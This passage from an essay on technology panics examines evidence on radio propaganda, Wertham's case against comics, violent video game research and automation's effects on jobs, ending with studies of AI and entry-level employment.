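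These results support the fear of propaganda, but with qualifications. Radio limited support for the Nazis until they controlled it, so its political effect depended on who ran it. Listeners also did not always accept what they heard, and the same broadcasts repelled people in some places. Hitler was already chancellor when the broadcasts began to favour him, so radio did not bring him to power.

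The United States had its own radio demagogue in Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose programme drew an estimated 30 million listeners a week. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but had turned against him by the 1936 election. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) used differences in signal strength to compare counties. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly how far a typical county was from the average, lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about two percentage points. The result held in a second test that compared the same counties before and after Coughlin turned against Roosevelt. Counties with more exposure in the late 1930s were also more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and they bought fewer war bonds. Roosevelt still won the 1936 election, carrying 46 of the 48 states.

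The gravest case came much later, during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, when the station RTLM encouraged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people took part in the violence. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect was indirect, because militia violence also rose in villages close to those with reception.

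In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the Rwandan genocide. He examined the station's reach, the timing and content of its broadcasts, and interviews with perpetrators, and concluded that radio mattered only in combination with the wider violence. His objection applies mainly to the idea that radio drove the whole genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate attributes about a tenth of the participation to radio, which is still an enormous harm.

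Some fears about radio in the 1930s were justified and others were not. Preston was wrong about its effect on children and the newspapers were wrong about the reaction to the Martian broadcast, but the letter writers who feared for democracy had identified a real danger. Each claim has to be judged separately, because a single verdict on radio would either overlook the propaganda or wrongly vindicate Preston. The fear that AI-generated content will sway elections, for example, has more in common with the fear of Coughlin than with the fear of crime serials.

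## Comic books and video games

Parents in the 1930s worried that radio thrillers frightened their children. By the early 1950s, many Americans believed that crime and horror comics were turning children into criminals. Critics later said much the same about violent video games, and psychologists have spent decades testing that claim.

### Fredric Wertham's case against comics

In 1953 publishers sold 6.5 comic books for every person in the United States. Market surveys found more than 90 percent of children read them, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry*. Since the late 1940s, publishers had aimed new storylines at young men returning from the Second World War. Comics had no age ratings and children constantly swapped them, so stories of crime, violence and sex soon reached younger readers. Judges,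 librarians, pharmacists and the national parent-teacher association complained.

The most prominent critic of comics was the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham. His *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) used case studies of children to argue that comics led to delinquency. That year he told a Senate subcommittee that as long as the crime comics industry existed in its present form, there were "no secure homes". He also called Superman comics "particularly injurious to the ethical development of children". The Supreme Court quoted both remarks in a 2011 ruling on video games, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (available on Justia).

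Wertham's book had no citations or bibliography, so readers could not check his cases. It still won professional approval, and the National Education Association chose it as book of the year.

Even accurate case studies could not have supported Wertham's conclusion. If nine in ten children read comics, about nine in ten young offenders would have read them even if comics had no effect. He would have needed to show that offenders read more crime comics than similar children who stayed out of trouble.

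About 200 children wrote to the subcommittee in defence of comics, and some pointed out that Poe and Shakespeare had plenty of murders too. The Child Study Association, whose director had complained about radio in 1935, had a staff member, Josette Frank, who worked on comics. The archivist Linnea Anderson writes that Frank's work backfired on the association as the panic grew, and that the association eventually took a more rigid position on "bad comics".

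Comics publishers responded by regulating themselves through a trade association and a Comics Code Authority, with strict rules on subjects from drug use to the punishment of criminals. These rules all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) by the CBLDF, a group that defends comics in court. New York's legislature passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional.

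### What Carol Tilley found in the archive

Wertham died in 1981, and most researchers could not see his papers at the Library of Congress until 2010. Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, searched them for the many letters from librarians that he had mentioned and found perhaps a dozen. She also recognised children from the book in his case notes, and noticed that their words in the notes did not match those in the book. In her 2012 article, quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*, she concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

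One case concerned a 13-year-old boy in counselling for sexually abusing a younger boy. Wertham described him as a special devotee of Batman and linked his behaviour to Batman and Robin. According to the notes, the boy preferred Superman, war comics and a title called *Crime Does Not Pay*. The notes also recorded that the younger boy had previously sexually assaulted the 13-year-old, which Wertham left out.

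In the book, Wertham presented the words of another patient, Carlisle, as though five different boys had spoken them. Carlisle was 15 and in counselling for truancy, petty theft and gang membership. Wertham also wrote that a girl named Dorothy played truant because she admired the comic-book heroine Sheena. He omitted that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. Dorothy was a colleague's patient, and Wertham had never met her.

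Tilley wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that some of Wertham's evidence was unaltered. Carlisle did say that one comic was instructive about burglaries and hold-ups, but he also said that he learned about robbery from films, and Wertham left that out. Readers who knew both remarks would have had much less reason to blame comics in particular.

Tilley's discovery discredited the best-known evidence against comics, but it could not show that comics were harmless. A defender of Wertham could also argue that the industry prevented the harm by adopting the Comics Code, which removed most crime comics from sale. There is no way to test that argument, because we can't observe the 1950s without the Code. But the general claim that violent entertainment makes children into criminals also applied to later media, which remained violent.

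### From television to the Supreme Court

Television was the next worry. Orben recounts that a U.S. task force called violence on television "one major contributory factor" in American violence, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged doctors not to play down television's effects just because the research lacked straightforward statistical proof, an argument that critics can use to keep raising the alarm whatever the studies find.

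By then, people were making the same complaint about video games. *Death Race*, a 1976 arcade game, drew protests because players scored points by driving over small human-like figures. In 1993 senators held hearings on more realistic games, including *Mortal Kombat*, and the following year the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board to rate games by age. After the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School, many commentators pointed out that the two student killers had played the shooting game *Doom*. Millions of other teenagers had played it too, so this evidence had the same weakness as Wertham's case studies.

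California went beyond ratings in 2005 and banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, recalled earlier campaigns against dime novels, films, radio dramas, comics and television, and called the law the latest in "a long series of failed attempts" to censor violent entertainment for minors.

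Besides citing history, Scalia examined California's evidence. Because the law restricted speech, the state had to show that it addressed an actual problem and that the restriction was necessary. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues, but the Court found that most of this research showed only correlation. Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violence on television. He also conceded that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* or looked at a picture of a gun. California had no plans to restrict cartoons, so Scalia doubted that it was pursuing the aim it claimed.

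The Court did not find that games are harmless. Scalia allowed that they might "present a problem", but he held the state to a standard that ambiguous evidence could not meet. Stephen Breyer, one of the two dissenters, read studies on both sides and would have upheld the law, though he admitted he could not say which studies were right.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was unconstitutional, in his view because its wording was too vague, but he criticised the majority's confidence. He warned judges against assuming that a new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing with which we are familiar".

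### What laboratory studies measure

Many researchers who believe that violent games increase aggression use the general aggression model. According to this model, repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, which makes aggressive feelings and behaviour more likely. Experimenters cannot let participants attack one another, so they look for mild substitutes. In one study that the Supreme Court described, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore".

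The most widely used laboratory test of aggressive behaviour is the competitive reaction time task. A participant races an opponent to press a button and chooses how loud or long a blast of noise the loser will hear. A louder blast counts as more aggressive. The task measures a willingness to do something unpleasant to a stranger. But the rules permit the noise and the opponent is usually imaginary, so few people would infer from a loud blast that someone is likely to commit an assault.

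Researchers can also score the task in many ways, for example by the loudness of the first blast or by the average over all rounds. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) cites a count of more than 155 scoring methods in a little over 125 papers. A researcher who tries several methods and reports only the one that gives a positive result can find an effect where none exists, without intending to deceive anyone.

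Even a real difference may not come from the violence, because some violent games are harder than the peaceful games that experimenters compare them with, and players who keep losing get frustrated. Short experiments also cannot show whether an effect lasts.

Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, tested people before and after a long period of playing violent video games. They used questionnaires and behavioural tests of aggression, and also measured empathy, impulsivity and mental health. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* mostly favours a link with aggression in its account of the research, but it lists their study among those that found no significant effect.

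### How the estimates shrank

Researchers looking for lasting effects usually compare how much violent gaming teenagers do with how aggressive they are, and express the relationship as a correlation, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.1 means that 0.01, or 1 percent, of the variation in aggression goes with variation in violent gaming. At that correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 teenagers who play violent games more than the typical teenager would also be more aggressive than the typical teenager, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

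In 2010 Anderson and colleagues combined the results of experiments, one-time surveys and studies that followed people over time. They concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. Hilgard and colleagues later reanalysed their data and found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. The bias was particularly strong among the studies that Anderson's team had rated best. Correcting for it made the overall effects smaller but barely changed the correlation between violent play and self-reported aggression. That correlation, from 37 studies with 29,113 participants, was 0.21, which explains about 4 percent of the variation.

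Much of the earlier research had tested college students, so Ferguson (2015), in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?*, combined only studies of children and adolescents. He used partial effects, which are adjusted for other influences, and found much weaker relationships than earlier reviews had. A commentary in the same journal, *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), called his use of partial effects unjustified. Adjusting for family trouble is sensible if that trouble leads a child both to fight and to play violent games. But if games make a child more hostile, adjusting for hostility removes part of the effect being measured.

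Aggressive children may also prefer violent games. To account for this, Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression*, used only studies that measured aggression at the start and again between three months and four years later. They found 24, with over 17,000 participants. According to Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*, they counted only overt physical aggression because critics had complained that much research measured aggressive thoughts or language. After adjustment for earlier aggression, the effect was 0.11, which can be read roughly like a correlation. It fell to about 0.08 when they adjusted for further influences.

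Hull told Scientific American that young players' "sense of right and wrong is being warped". That is a large claim to base on such a small effect, and his analysis measured fighting, not moral judgement.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson re-examined the follow-up research in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (2020). They argued that Prescott and colleagues had missed several studies and had sometimes recorded larger effects than the original papers reported. They also preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan in advance so that they could not choose whichever method gave the result they preferred. With 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, they found an overall effect of 0.059.

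Drummond and colleagues then gave each study a point for each of six good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression or having someone other than the player rate the violence in a game. Effects were smaller in studies with more of these practices, and the estimate for the better-designed group was 0.012, which could not be distinguished from zero. Effects were also slightly smaller in studies that followed people for longer, though larger effects would be expected if harm built up over time. The average effect was 0.114 in studies that cited no research against their own hypothesis, compared with 0.032 in the rest, which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced their results.

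| Analysis | Data | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hilgard and colleagues' reanalysis | 37 studies, 29,113 people | 0.21 |
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusted for earlier aggression | 24 studies, over 17,000 people | 0.11 |
| Prescott and colleagues, with further adjustments | The same studies | 0.08 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all studies | 28 samples, about 21,000 people | 0.06 |
| Drummond and colleagues, better-designed studies | Part of the same data | 0.01 |

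Some of this decline occurs because the first figure describes how aggressive players are, while the others address a harder question, whether players become more aggressive. Prescott and Drummond also used many of the same studies, so their results are not independent. The lowest figure comes from an exploratory analysis outside the preregistered plan, and Ferguson had long been a critic of the field. Still, the estimates fall as researchers remove known sources of error, which would be unlikely if those errors had been hiding a large effect.

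### A null result and an attempted truce

Przybylski and Weinstein designed a new survey to avoid the earlier problems. A journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data. They recruited 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and asked which games they played and for how long. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up the official European ratings to see which games were violent. Parents or other carers reported how often the teenagers had fought, bullied or otherwise misbehaved in the past month.

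Before adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, well below the earlier 0.21. After adjustment for sex and the teenagers' own ratings of their aggressive tendencies, the effect was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10. That range ruled out an effect near 0.21 but not the 0.08 that Prescott and colleagues had found. Adjusting for aggressive tendencies may also have removed some of the effect, if games had influenced those tendencies. Like Mary Preston's study of radio, the survey could not show which came first, in this case the gaming or the aggression.

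The teenagers had also rated how strongly they agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with aggressive behaviour. Przybylski and Weinstein pointed out that, without a preregistered plan, they might have picked out this correlation and written a paper about it.

By this time, the two sides also disagreed about how divided researchers were. Dartmouth's *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), which announced Prescott's results, stated that most researchers accepted the link and only "a vocal minority" disputed it, while Przybylski and Weinstein described the research as sharply divided.

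Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, suggested that the disagreement was partly about how researchers reported their results. They estimated what share of the effects in each of three rival reviews exceeded various sizes, not only whether the average was statistically significant. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, most effects in each review were above zero, but only slightly. Mathur and VanderWeele concluded that the reviews agreed on a consistent but small harmful effect.

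Critics replied in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content* that Mathur and VanderWeele's analysis treated good and bad reviews as equally reliable. If the same flaws push most studies' results slightly above zero, agreement between them proves little. Mathur and VanderWeele had acknowledged that their method could not resolve such problems. They added, in a response preserved on the annotation site Hypothesis, that a tiny effect can matter when very many people play. That is true if games cause the effect, which is disputed.

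The argument continued in 2026. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel had followed Czech adolescents for two years from the age of 11 and found little support for the general aggression model. The psychologists Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and called that conclusion unwarranted. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied that their critics had miscalculated some scores. For example, one participant had played games rated 2, 4 and 3 for violence, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's data gave 4. Lacko and colleagues admitted that some results changed with the scoring method, but said that no method consistently supported the model. They also complained that the model's defenders could explain a rise, a fall or no change in aggression equally well, which would make it untestable.

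### Violent crime and everyday aggression

People feared that video games would lead to murder and other serious crimes as well as minor aggression. In 2015, the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. Ferguson and others argued in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* that the evidence was too weak even for the link to aggression. The association still linked violent games to minor aggression, such as yelling and pushing, in a 2020 resolution, but warned against blaming games for violence.

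Juvenile violent crime in the United States fell by 36 percent while video games became far more popular, according to CEI's *Supreme Court*, a commentary by a think tank that had joined a brief against California's law. Many things influence crime, so the decline doesn't show that games reduce violence or that they have no effect on it. Crime might have fallen slightly more if nobody had played. But if violent games were as powerful as their fiercest critics claimed, crime should have risen sharply as they spread, unless something even more powerful was pushing it down.

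Age ratings cannot explain why the predicted crime wave never came, because many teenagers played violent games anyway. In Przybylski and Weinstein's survey, 68 percent of the boys and 49 percent of the girls had played at least one in the past month. With so many teenagers exposed, a large effect would be hard to miss. The claim that violent games cause a great deal of violent crime was therefore a false alarm. The research does not rule out a small effect on minor aggression, although the better studies make even that less likely.

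Compulsive play is a separate worry that these findings don't settle. A teenager who cannot stop playing a game, violent or not, may lose sleep and friends and fall behind at school without ever hitting anyone. The World Health Organization now recognises gaming disorder as a diagnosis, though some researchers have warned in open letters that claims about the addictiveness of games may be overstated. A stricter definition of addiction than Preston's would cover only a minority of players, and evidence about the average player could easily miss the harm to that minority.

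## Automation and jobs, from the Luddites to AI

Rising total employment can hide harm to the workers whom machines replace, who may never earn as much again. Warnings about automation tend to combine two predictions, that machines will ruin particular groups of workers and that they will leave society as a whole short of work. Machines have ruined many groups of workers, but they have not so far left any country permanently short of work. Popular lists of technology panics often obscure this difference by counting the fear of machines as a single false alarm.

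### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

In 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing stocking frames, the machines that knitted hosiery. The movement started among knitters in the Midlands and spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. The knitters worked on frames themselves, so they had no general objection to machines. They complained from experience that employers used frames to make shoddy goods with untrained workers, which drove down pay. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the army helped suppress the movement.

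*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats the Luddites as the first in a long line of forecasters who said machines would make human labour redundant. But the Luddites were defending their own livelihoods, and did not claim that England would run out of work.

The handloom weavers suffered worse. Machines helped them at first, because mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and raised the demand for people to weave it. By the 1820s Britain had, by common estimates, more than 200,000 cotton handloom weavers, but their pay had already been falling for years. A weaver who earned over 20 shillings a week around 1805 earned less than half that by the early 1830s. Weaving plain cloth was easy to learn, so newcomers kept crowding into the trade. Britain had only a few thousand power looms in the 1810s, too few to explain the early fall in pay. Power looms then spread quickly,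 and by the 1860s cotton handloom weaving had almost disappeared.

The weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and described their poverty to its committees, but Parliament refused to fix wages. The weavers were right to be alarmed, although machinery was only one cause of their ruin.

Other displaced workers found it easier to adapt. Photography largely replaced silhouettes and other older kinds of portrait, and in 1863 the painter and photographer Henri Le Secq said it had killed portraiture as a livelihood. But many portraitists had taken up the camera themselves, as *Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018) recounts. Their skill with sitters was still useful, whereas a handloom weaver's skill was worth little in a factory, where owners could hire women and children to tend power looms for less.

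Britain as a whole did not run short of jobs, but workers waited decades to share in the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker grew by more than a third between 1800 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices stagnated. Other historians find somewhat more wage growth. Allen named the period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Wages later rose along with output.

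### From Ricardo to the Triple Revolution

The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited every class. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* to say that he had been mistaken. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on workers and then has some of them build a machine. Once the machine is running, the capitalist has only £5,500 left to spend on labour. He makes the same profit as before from a smaller output, and the workers whom the other £7,500 supported lose their jobs.

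This thought experiment showed only that machinery could harm workers as a class. Ricardo expected the harm to be milder in practice, because employers would introduce machines gradually and invest some of their extra savings in hiring. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because that would drive capital abroad.

John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He used it for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this a temporary problem, though lists of failed prophets often include him. He predicted that within a century people would be several times richer and might work only 15 hours a week. Incomes in rich countries have risen roughly as he expected, but most full-time employees still work more than 30 hours a week.

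About a quarter of the American workforce was unemployed in 1933, mainly because spending had collapsed, though many people blamed machines. Employment recovered fully when demand surged during the Second World War, even though factories had kept their machines and installed more.

The alarm returned with the computer. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, drafted an article for *The New York Times* that predicted mass unemployment and "the factory substantially without employees". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the draft and counts this among his predictions that did not come true.

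In March 1964 a group of scholars and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery would let industry produce almost without limit using less and less labour. Most people could then no longer rely on a job to support them, so the government should guarantee them an income. As evidence, they cited unemployment that had stayed above 5 percent for years.

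A national commission set up later that year concluded in 1966 that the unemployment was due mainly to weak demand, and that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general. Even so, it proposed public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families.

By then unemployment had fallen below 4 percent. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War had contributed, so one could argue that the government averted the harm. But the memorandum's signatories had thought that the link between growth and jobs was breaking, and that link held. The number of Americans in work has more than doubled since 1964, so the memorandum's forecast of a society short of work was a false alarm.

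### Telephone operators and industrial robots

National totals cannot isolate the effect of a single machine, because other things change at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found a better test in the automation of American telephone exchanges. In 1920 AT&T was the country's largest employer, and its operators, nearly all young women, connected calls by hand. Over the next two decades the company installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network, one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, automated in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

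Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to track employment in about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to automated telephone exchanges by 1940. In those cities, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after the switch. Operating had provided about 2 percent of jobs for young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. Because turnover was high, automation may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in some age groups.

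Feigenbaum and Gross traced existing operators across censuses, using family trees because many had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working than those from cities that had not, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. A 1933 government report had followed 78 displaced operators for a year. The telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, and 33 had found jobs in other industries, leaving 27 in neither group. Many of the 78 had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

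Young women who entered the labour market after the switch fared much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, because secretarial and restaurant work grew as operator jobs declined. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, though wage data for the period are limited. In a separate research brief, they note that people in the 1920s and 1930s wrongly feared that job opportunities for young women were gone for good.

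This recovery did not happen everywhere. In cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had weakened demand, job losses seem to have outweighed the new work. Mechanical switches replaced only one narrow task, so workers could move into many other jobs.

Research on industrial robots is less reassuring. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas specialised in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking. An American industry might buy robots because it was in trouble, so they predicted each area's exposure from how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

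American industry added about one robot per thousand workers in those years, so the implied national job loss was small. But it had not disappeared by the end of the period. The national estimate also depends on assumptions about how much other areas gained from cheaper goods. Researchers in Germany found that robots destroyed manufacturing jobs there, but growth in services offset the losses.

### Why total employment recovered

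A machine that saves labour also lowers the cost of what it makes. If competition leads producers to lower their prices, people buy more, and producing the extra output takes labour. Whether employment in the trade rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price.

Suppose that 100 weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a day and sell it at £1 a yard. A new loom doubles each weaver's output to 20 yards, and the price halves. If the elasticity of demand is constant, the amount sold is multiplied by 2 to the power of that elasticity.

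| Elasticity of demand | Yards sold a day | Weavers needed | Spending on cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new loom | 1,000 | 100 | £1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | £707 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | £1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 | £2,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, 29 weavers lose their jobs. But buyers now spend £293 less on cloth and can spend that money on shoes or theatre tickets, which creates work for other people. Total employment may recover while the 29 weavers stay poor, because they may not live near the new jobs or know how to do them.

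The elasticity of demand can also change over time. When cloth is expensive and most people own few clothes, a lower price brings in many new buyers. Once people have enough clothes, further productivity gains mostly reduce the number of workers. As productivity grew, textile employment rose for much of the nineteenth century and fell in the twentieth.

Lower prices only increase demand for existing kinds of work, and much of today's work is new. The economist David Autor and colleagues searched eight decades of census job titles and estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Esposito and Zhang report that the share was 74 percent among professionals. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation has a displacement effect when machines take over tasks, and that a reinstatement effect may offset it when people take on new ones. The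 secretaries who replaced the telephone operators are an example. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

The 60 percent figure does not show that automation creates as much work as it destroys. Some new job titles probably rename old work, and new work may have causes unrelated to machines. The count also depends heavily on the method. Using Autor's data, Esposito and Zhang estimated that 11.4 percent of American labour in 2000 was in job titles added during the 1990s, while an earlier study using a different catalogue of titles put new work at 4.4 percent that year.

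New jobs often come from new companies, so they take time to appear. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, built a model of this delay. A sudden gain in AI efficiency in the model immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent, and they recover after about seven years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why the speed of adoption matters.

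### The radiologists who were supposed to be unneeded

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that software would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. At the time, programs were improving fast at recognising images.

By 2025 regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but American hospitals were still struggling to fill radiology posts, and training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton acknowledged that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis.

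Hinton knew much more about software than about the work of a radiologist. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. If software lets them read each scan faster, hospitals may order more scans, just as people bought much more cloth when its price fell. Better systems may yet reduce the number of radiologists, but following his 2016 advice to stop training them would have made the present shortage worse, because a radiologist takes about a decade to train.

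### Young workers since ChatGPT

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He sees new systems before the public does, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing they are powerful. The period he gave has not ended, but there is already some evidence on entry-level work.

The most detailed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the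 most exposed group grew by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if employment there had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

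Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks. Among telephone operators, existing workers suffered most and newcomers adapted, but with AI, newcomers have so far been hit harder and existing workers have mostly kept their jobs.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in government employment records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

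But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so something else may have caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Others blame remote work. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

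Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for them. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Approximate range |
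|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate and adjusting for remote work reduces it only a little, but adjusting for education halves it. If something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

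The timing also fits more than one explanation. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had grown unusually fast early in the pandemic, so some of the later decline was a return to normal. By November 2022, however, employment in these jobs had returned to about its earlier level relative to other jobs, and it has since fallen about 17 percentage points below that level. A temporary shock would probably have faded by now. But Employ America, a policy group, notes that only 3.7 percent of firms reported using AI in September 2023. AI is therefore unlikely to explain much of the decline in the first year after ChatGPT, though that figure is not evidence about what happened later.

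The ADP firms may also be atypical. In a Census Bureau survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the payroll data it was 13 points. Both sources showed similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. Their results differed most in education, health and public administration. The decline may therefore be real in some white-collar industries but much smaller in the economy as a whole.

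Unemployment figures give less support to the alarm. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Because those without degrees are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is behind the weak labour market. This is evidence against AI as the main cause of youth unemployment, but a general slump doesn't by itself explain why exposed and unexposed jobs have diverged.

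In September 2026 the economists Robert Fairlie and J. Wu reported no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026). This is compatible with the payroll findings, because a graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. Evidence from other countries is also mixed. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements had declined in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In Germany, researchers found no significant effect on workers in their twenties after allowing for remote work and the recession.

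Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced workers. In an experiment, each manager considered a long-term need for extra staff and rated how likely the firm was to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers who read that the work required judgement rated this 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale than those who read that it was routine. Firms may not act on these intentions. If they do, they could later run short of experienced staff, because many people learn a profession by doing its routine work.

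The evidence makes it plausible that AI has already kept some young people from getting a first white-collar job, but it does not support the claim that AI has caused a society-wide shortage of work.

### Whether AI could take the new jobs too

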